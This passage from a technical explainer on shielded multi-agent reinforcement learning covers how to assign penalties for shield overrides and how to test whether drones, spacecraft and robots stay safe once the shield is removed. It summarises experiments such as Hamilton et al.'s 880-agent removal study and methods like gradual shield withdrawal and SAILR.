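At the gap, if both drones propose GO, either could have prevented the override by proposing WAIT. Both are therefore penalised $c$, just as when the designer penalises both, and the tie-break rule doesn't affect who is penalised. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ chose, so it doesn't change which of its actions is best. The agent has the same incentives as if it were penalised for every override in the team, but with much less noise. For example, if ten drones meet in pairs at five gaps, a team-wide penalty would penalise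 each drone for clashes at the other four gaps, which the difference charge leaves out.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) uses a related rule for harm that several agents cause together, such as damage to their surroundings. Its algorithm, RECON, calculates an agent's blame as the current penalty minus the lowest penalty the agent could have achieved, then divides the joint penalty among the agents according to their blame. At the gap, this rule would penalise each drone by $c/2$, so when B always goes, A would wait only if $c$ exceeded 12.

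Which agents are penalised can depend on what their actions are compared with. When the blue agent in the corridor stays in cell 3 and orange tries to move in from cell 4, the shield stops orange. If actions are compared with a default of staying, only orange is penalised, because blue already stayed. If they are compared with the best action each agent could have taken, blue is penalised too, because it could have moved left and made room. Penalising blue may be right if it is blocking the corridor for no reason, but not if it has reached its target and is supposed to stay there.

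Comparisons that change one agent's action at a time also miss what agents cause together. In the earlier road example, the third car could have avoided the override by stopping, but the two cars it was trying to cross in front of could have avoided it only by acting together. The third car therefore receives the whole penalty, so the penalties favour groups just as the shield does. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) instead measures each agent's responsibility for a safety violation by working out what each possible subset of agents could have prevented by acting differently. The Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a total among participants, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the group. In the road example it assigns two thirds of the penalty to the third car and one sixth to each of the other two. The number of subsets doubles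 with each additional agent, so a designer would have to restrict the calculation to agents close to the conflict.

Neither of these methods was designed for shield overrides. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues didn't compare their rule with any other. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains the same team under a joint shield with different rules for which agents are penalised, so the differences calculated at the gap remain predictions.

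## What happens when the shield is removed?

A penalty can teach drone B to propose WAIT, so that the shield rarely has to act. Even then, the drones may not be able to fly without the shield. A removal test checks whether they can. The designer stops the learning, runs the trained policies with the shield on, then runs them again with it off. A drop in safety or success in the second run shows shield dependence.

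The rewards drones earn with the shield on don't reveal the collisions that happen when it is removed. Suppose the drones trained without a penalty and no longer explore at random. Both propose GO. A earns 10 and B earns 4 in every encounter while the shield is on, but once it is off, they collide in the first encounter and lose 100 each. If B instead learned gradually, as in the replicator equation, it proposes GO about 71% of the time, and the drones collide in about 71% of encounters with the shield off.

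With an override penalty of 1, B learns to propose WAIT, and A earns 10 points and B earns 4 whether the shield is on or off. But if each drone still acts at random 5% of the time, both propose GO in about 2.4% of encounters. Without the shield to catch these cases, A's average falls by about 2.7 points per encounter and B's by about 2.5.

### The test on 880 agents

Hamilton and colleagues focused their 2022 study on this test. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and ran each final policy for 100 episodes with the filter and without it. The set-ups combined three tasks, two algorithms (PPO and soft actor-critic), four kinds of filter and five ways of training.

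In the first task, the agent had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The docking filter enforced speed limits, one of which became stricter as the craft got closer.

The filters differed in how they checked for safety and how they intervened. An explicit filter checks the state against a safe region that engineers worked out in advance, while an implicit filter simulates a backup controller to see whether that controller could still keep the system safe. When an action fails the check, a switching filter hands control to the backup controller, and a correcting filter changes the action as little as possible.

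The five ways of training were:

- no filter and no penalty;
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking a safety rule;
- a filter and no penalty;
- a filter with an override penalty;
- a filter, with the executed action stored in place of the proposed one.

The table shows how often PPO agents docked successfully under the first four, in per cent, with the filter on (first number) and off (second number).

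| Task and filter | No filter, no penalty | No filter, violation penalty | Filter, no penalty | Filter, override penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit switching | 60 → 47 | 67 → 68 | 85 → 83 | 88 → 89 |
| 2D, explicit correcting | 61 → 37 | 68 → 69 | 96 → 23 | 93 → 80 |
| 2D, implicit switching | 73 → 27 | 91 → 93 | 92 → 34 | 73 → 46 |
| 2D, implicit correcting | 49 → 20 | 78 → 76 | 96 → 19 | 95 → 77 |
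| 3D, explicit switching | 28 → 23 | 90 → 89 | 60 → 55 | 94 → 93 |
| 3D, explicit correcting | 44 → 28 | 88 → 89 | 68 → 54 | 89 → 89 |
| 3D, implicit switching | 35 → 27 | 81 → 79 | 50 → 44 | 89 → 92 |
| 3D, implicit correcting | 3 → 26 | 3 → 80 | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 |

In the two-dimensional task with the implicit switching filter and no penalty, removing the filter cut the success rate from 92% to 34% and the average return from 2.02 to −22.39. Episodes lasted 176 steps instead of 483, and the craft broke a speed limit on about 148 of those steps. The policy had evidently learned to fly fast and rely on the filter to brake. In the three-dimensional task with a penalty, the agents did as well without the filter (92% success, return 2.07) as with it (89%, 2.04).

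Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. Even in the set-ups with large drops, only some of the ten agents became dependent, and which ones did varied with the random seed.

The table also shows that removing the filter can hurt agents that never trained under one. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty did worse without the filter too, for instance 27% instead of 73%. A filter can improve the results of a bad policy whether or not the policy was trained with it. It is fairer to compare the second numbers in each row. There, agents trained under a filter without a penalty did about as well as agents trained with neither, or better, in six of the eight rows. They had no signal that speeding was wrong, and in most rows they did much worse than the agents penalized for violations.

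Small differences in the table mean little. The agents in the first two columns trained without a filter, so when the filter is off, the four two-dimensional rows should be repeats of the same experiment. With a violation penalty, those repeats gave success rates of 68%, 69%, 93% and 76%, a spread of 25 points. Drops of 60 or 70 points are far larger than that, but a gap of 12 points, such as the one between 34% and 46%, could be chance.

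Agents can also remain able to complete the task after the shield is removed but behave unsafely. Agents trained in two dimensions with the explicit switching filter and no penalty docked almost as often without the filter as with it. However, without the filter they broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps, compared with about 1 of 703 for agents trained with a penalty. A removal test that records only task completion would miss this difference.

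In the last row, the filter intervened on almost every step and kept agents from docking. Removing it let the agents trained on violation penalties succeed in 80% of episodes.

The other set-ups are less informative. On the pendulum, nearly all the agents kept it upright with and without the filter, because the reward already favoured the safe behaviour. The exception was PPO with executed actions stored, whose pendulum fell after about 65 of 200 steps on average when the filter was off. In docking, PPO agents trained this way almost never succeeded. Hamilton and colleagues found dependence on the filter less often with soft actor-critic, but its agents rarely learned to dock even with the filter, so removing it could not lower their success rate much.

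### Keeping the shield or doing without it

Hamilton and colleagues evaluate the training methods with the filter off, and find that penalising violations without any filter during training performs best. Among filters, they prefer explicit switching ones, which wait until the last moment to intervene and so let the agent collect more varied experience.

Studies that favour training under a filter usually test with the filter on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against ever removing it. On their drone, a penalty weight of 1 gave the best return with the filter (214) but only 31 without it, while a weight of 10 gave 211 either way, so a designer would choose 10 over 1 only if the filter will be removed. Könighofer and colleagues concluded from their unshielded Snake games that the shield should stay on after training. In the touchdown game of Wu and colleagues, adding the filter only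 for the matches hardly raised the policies' win rate. The two recommendations therefore apply to different cases, and a team that trains with a shield should first decide whether the shield will be there in operation.

The main argument for keeping the shield is that the safety guarantee comes from the shield, not the trained network. The network might be safe in every test and still fail in a state nobody tried. A thousand test encounters without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, drones that meet a hundred times a day could still collide every few days.

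There are practical reasons for running without a shield. A shield may need computing power or accurate sensing that a robot doesn't have on board. It may be so cautious that it interferes with the task. A joint shield also needs every agent's proposed action at every step, so it stops working if the radio link fails.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a team can keep its shield and still train policies that would be safe without it. A shield failure then wouldn't immediately cause a crash. However, these policies give up some return by staying further from the limit than the shield requires.

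### Training policies that no longer need it

The simplest method is to penalise agents for each override. This helped in most of the docking set-ups, but the penalty has to be large enough. In two-dimensional docking with the explicit correcting filter, the penalised agents still triggered about 199 overrides per episode. At 0.001 each, the penalties totalled about 0.2, while the reward for docking was 1. The agents therefore had little incentive to stop relying on the filter, and their success rate dropped from 93% to 80% without it.

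A second method is to withdraw the shield gradually. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six small grid worlds where a single agent sees only part of its surroundings. Their shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. It tracks which states are possible given everything the agent has observed, and permits an action only if the agent stays safe in all of them.

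The agents learned with the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. Then the researchers either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability $p$ that they lowered from 1 to 0. Whenever the shield was off, the agent could take an unsafe action and receive the negative reward for it. The table gives the average number of violations across the six grid worlds for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

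| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, the agent broke the safety rule in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. During a thousand safe episodes, it had learned where the reward was but not which actions to avoid, because it had never been able to choose them. Carr and colleagues explain that such an agent relies too heavily on the shield and still has to learn about unsafe actions.

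Gradual withdrawal worked far better, although the count of 27 violations was low partly because the shield still blocked most unsafe actions while $p$ was high. The 5 violations afterwards are better evidence that the agent had learned to avoid unsafe actions. These agents kept learning after the shield was switched off, so the experiment measures both how much they depended on it and how well they recovered. Gradual withdrawal also requires some violations to happen. Carr and colleagues intend it for shields that are too cautious, in tasks where a violation is unfortunate but not critical.

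A third method changes what an override looks like to the learner. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present an algorithm called SAILR, which relies on a backup policy $\mu$ that is probably safe but need not be good at the task. For each proposed action, it estimates $\bar Q(s, a)$, the chance of ending in an unsafe state after taking $a$ and then following the backup policy. It compares this with the chance if the backup policy acts straight away:

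$$\bar A(s, a) = \bar Q(s, a) - \bar Q(s, \mu).$$

If the difference is too large, the backup policy takes over. The learner's data leaves out what happens next and records the episode as ending at that moment with a reward of −1.

Penalizing overrides removes the reason to depend on the shield. Under the original shield, drone B keeps proposing GO because it still earns 4 when overridden. If every override earned it −1 instead, proposing GO would earn it an average of $10(1-p) - p = 10 - 11p$, where $p$ is now the probability that A proposes GO, and B would do better by waiting once $p$ passed two thirds. A policy that does well on such data rarely triggers the backup policy, so it behaves almost the same when the shield is removed.

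Wagener and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for the trained policy $\hat\pi$ running alone. Suppose $\hat\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the modified problem. Then

$$\bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar V^{\mu} + \varepsilon, \qquad V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\, P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\bar V$ is a policy's discounted probability of failure and $V$ its return in the original task. $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that a comparison policy $\pi^*$, such as the best safe one, would trigger an intervention. The first inequality means that the policy is nearly as safe as the backup policy. The second limits how much return the learner can lose because it can't discover rewards that an intervention keeps it from reaching. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy would trigger an intervention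 in 1% of runs, the learner may lose up to 2 points. If it would trigger one in 10% of runs, the learner may lose up to 20.

The guarantee assumes that an unsafe state ends all further reward, that the backup policy is safe from the starting state, and that the intervention rule meets some technical conditions. Its weak point is $\varepsilon$, the policy's shortfall from the best return, which nobody can measure for a neural network. This shortfall adds directly to the bound on the probability of failure, so a policy only 1 point short of a best return of 100 already has a bound above 100%. In the simulated robot tasks, SAILR did better than this worst case. It learned policies that ran safely without interventions, and it had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard safe-learning methods.

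More recent work uses barrier functions only during training. A barrier function $h$ is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, and the filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

so the system may approach the edge only at a speed that shrinks with the remaining distance. If $h$ is a drone's distance from a wall in metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the drone may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 from half a metre.

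In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) apply such a filter in simulation and add a reward term based on the same barrier condition. They argue that both are needed, because with the filter alone the policy may never learn the constraint, and with the reward term alone nothing stops unsafe actions during training and the result depends heavily on the term's weight. They trained policies with PPO for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world with no filter running. Humanoid robots have little computing power to spare, which would make an onboard filter hard to run, and they estimate their own position imprecisely, which would make it prone to error.

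Yang and colleagues prove that the filter works in a simulator that advances in small time steps, with an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. The proof covers only a simplified model of the motion with the filter on. The evidence for safety after the filter is removed comes from experiments, which, like those of Carr and of Wagener, involve only one learner.

Another option is to tell the learner what an unsafe action would have led to. Hamilton and colleagues describe storing two records after an override, one for the executed action and one with an estimated outcome for the blocked action, but leave this for future work. If the estimate is right, the second record would give both drones −100 for (GO, GO) at the gap, as the override penalties of 110 and 104 did earlier.

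### Dependence on a teammate's shield

In a team, an agent can depend on a shield that has never overridden it. The shield never overrides drone A, but A and B fly into each other when it is removed. Counting each agent's own overrides is a reasonable shortcut with one learner, but here it would miss A's dependence on the shield.

The gap also shows how gradual withdrawal might work in a team. Let $f$ be the chance that the shield fails to act when both drones propose GO, and suppose that each proposes GO 97.5% of the time. B does better by waiting once $f$ exceeds about 0.25%, because GO earns it almost nothing extra. A does better by waiting only once $f$ exceeds about 5.7%. If the designer raises $f$ slowly enough for B to learn to wait before $f$ reaches A's threshold, the collisions nearly stop and A keeps its right of way. If the shield disappears all at once, each drone suddenly loses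 about 97 points on average by choosing GO, both learn to wait, and they have to find a new arrangement by trial and error.

With the coin-toss rule, each drone has reason to wait once $f$ exceeds about 3%. Both reach that point together, so withdrawing the shield slowly doesn't by itself settle who should yield. At $f = 0.25\%$, B would have to learn from one collision in every 400 clashes. An override penalty of 0.26 gives B the same incentive without any collisions.

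No published experiment appears to have tested a team without the joint shield it trained under. The closest work is Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee's *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). Their filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route, and requires the vehicles to keep a safe distance throughout. They use it as a reward during early training, and as a filter both while the policy adapts to new maps and in operation.

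One of Xu and colleagues' aims is a policy that is safer in itself, so that the filter intervenes less. They note that a filter alone leaves the policy unchanged, and that a policy relying on it keeps proposing unsafe actions. In a simulation based on recorded roundabout traffic, their vehicles had no collisions and cut the median travel time by 14% compared with the human drivers. But the filter was on, so these results can't show how the policy would perform without it.

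### Pairing agents trained in different roles

The penalty made B safe by teaching it a role that works only with a partner that has learned the other role. Suppose an operator forms a new pair from drones in several trained teams, and each drone sees the gap the same way from either side. The table gives the rewards before penalties, with the drone in the second position yielding whenever the shield has to act.

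| Pair at the gap | Trained without penalty: shield on | Trained without penalty: shield off | Trained with penalty on B: shield on | Trained with penalty on B: shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained as A, one as B | 10, 4 | −100, −100 | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
| Both trained as A | 10, 4 | −100, −100 | 10, 4 | −100, −100 |
| Both trained as B | 10, 4 | −100, −100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The drones trained without a penalty are interchangeable while the shield is on, but none is safe without it. The penalised drones pass the removal test in their original pairs, but two drones trained as A collide without the shield. Two trained as B both wait, so they don't collide but never get through. Turning the shield on doesn't help them, because it only blocks unsafe actions and can't make a waiting drone go.

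Under the coin-toss rule, the problem is harder to spot. With a penalty above 6, two separate policies settle into fixed roles, but which policy gets which role is random. If the operator takes the first drone from one training run and the second from another, both go in about a quarter of such pairs, both wait in another quarter, and only half of the pairs work. The drones in each run would pass a removal test with their own partners, so a useful test for a team also pairs agents from different runs.

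The designer can avoid this by training every drone in both positions and giving it an input that indicates which drone has priority. The drones can then learn the rule "go if you have priority", which works with any partner that learned the same rule. The input takes over part of the shield's job, so something must still assign priorities consistently after the shield is removed.

### When only one agent's shield fails

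A shield can also fail partially, in ways that don't arise with a single agent. One drone's shield software may crash, or one vehicle may lose contact with the rest while the others keep operating. The danger depends on how the shield divides the work.

With the fixed tie-break rule and no penalty, a failure on A's side changes nothing as long as B still receives A's proposals, because the shield never acts on A. A failure on B's side leads to a collision almost every time. With the coin toss, a failure on either side makes about half the clashes end in a collision, because the toss picks the faulty drone to yield in half of them.

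Per-agent filters that allow for anything the other drone might do are the most robust. A's filter keeps A out of the gap whatever B does, so the drones collide only if both filters fail. The drawback, as calculated earlier, is that neither drone ever uses the gap.

Shields that let agents rely on each other lie in between. Under the contracts of Adalat and colleagues, one agent's shield permits an action because another agent has an obligation, and the permission is unsafe if the other agent's shield stops enforcing that obligation. Xu and colleagues split the distance requirement for each pair of vehicles between the two vehicles, and only both parts together guarantee the distance. Their guarantee therefore assumes that all vehicles cooperate and that messages arrive reliably and without delay.

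A penalty on overrides protects against some of these failures, since a B that has learned to wait does no harm when its shield fails. The penalty doesn't help if a repair crew then replaces B with a drone trained as A. Ten drones have 1,024 combinations of shields on and off, too many to test one by one in a realistic simulator. Testing the team with every shield off, and then with each one off by itself, takes eleven tests.
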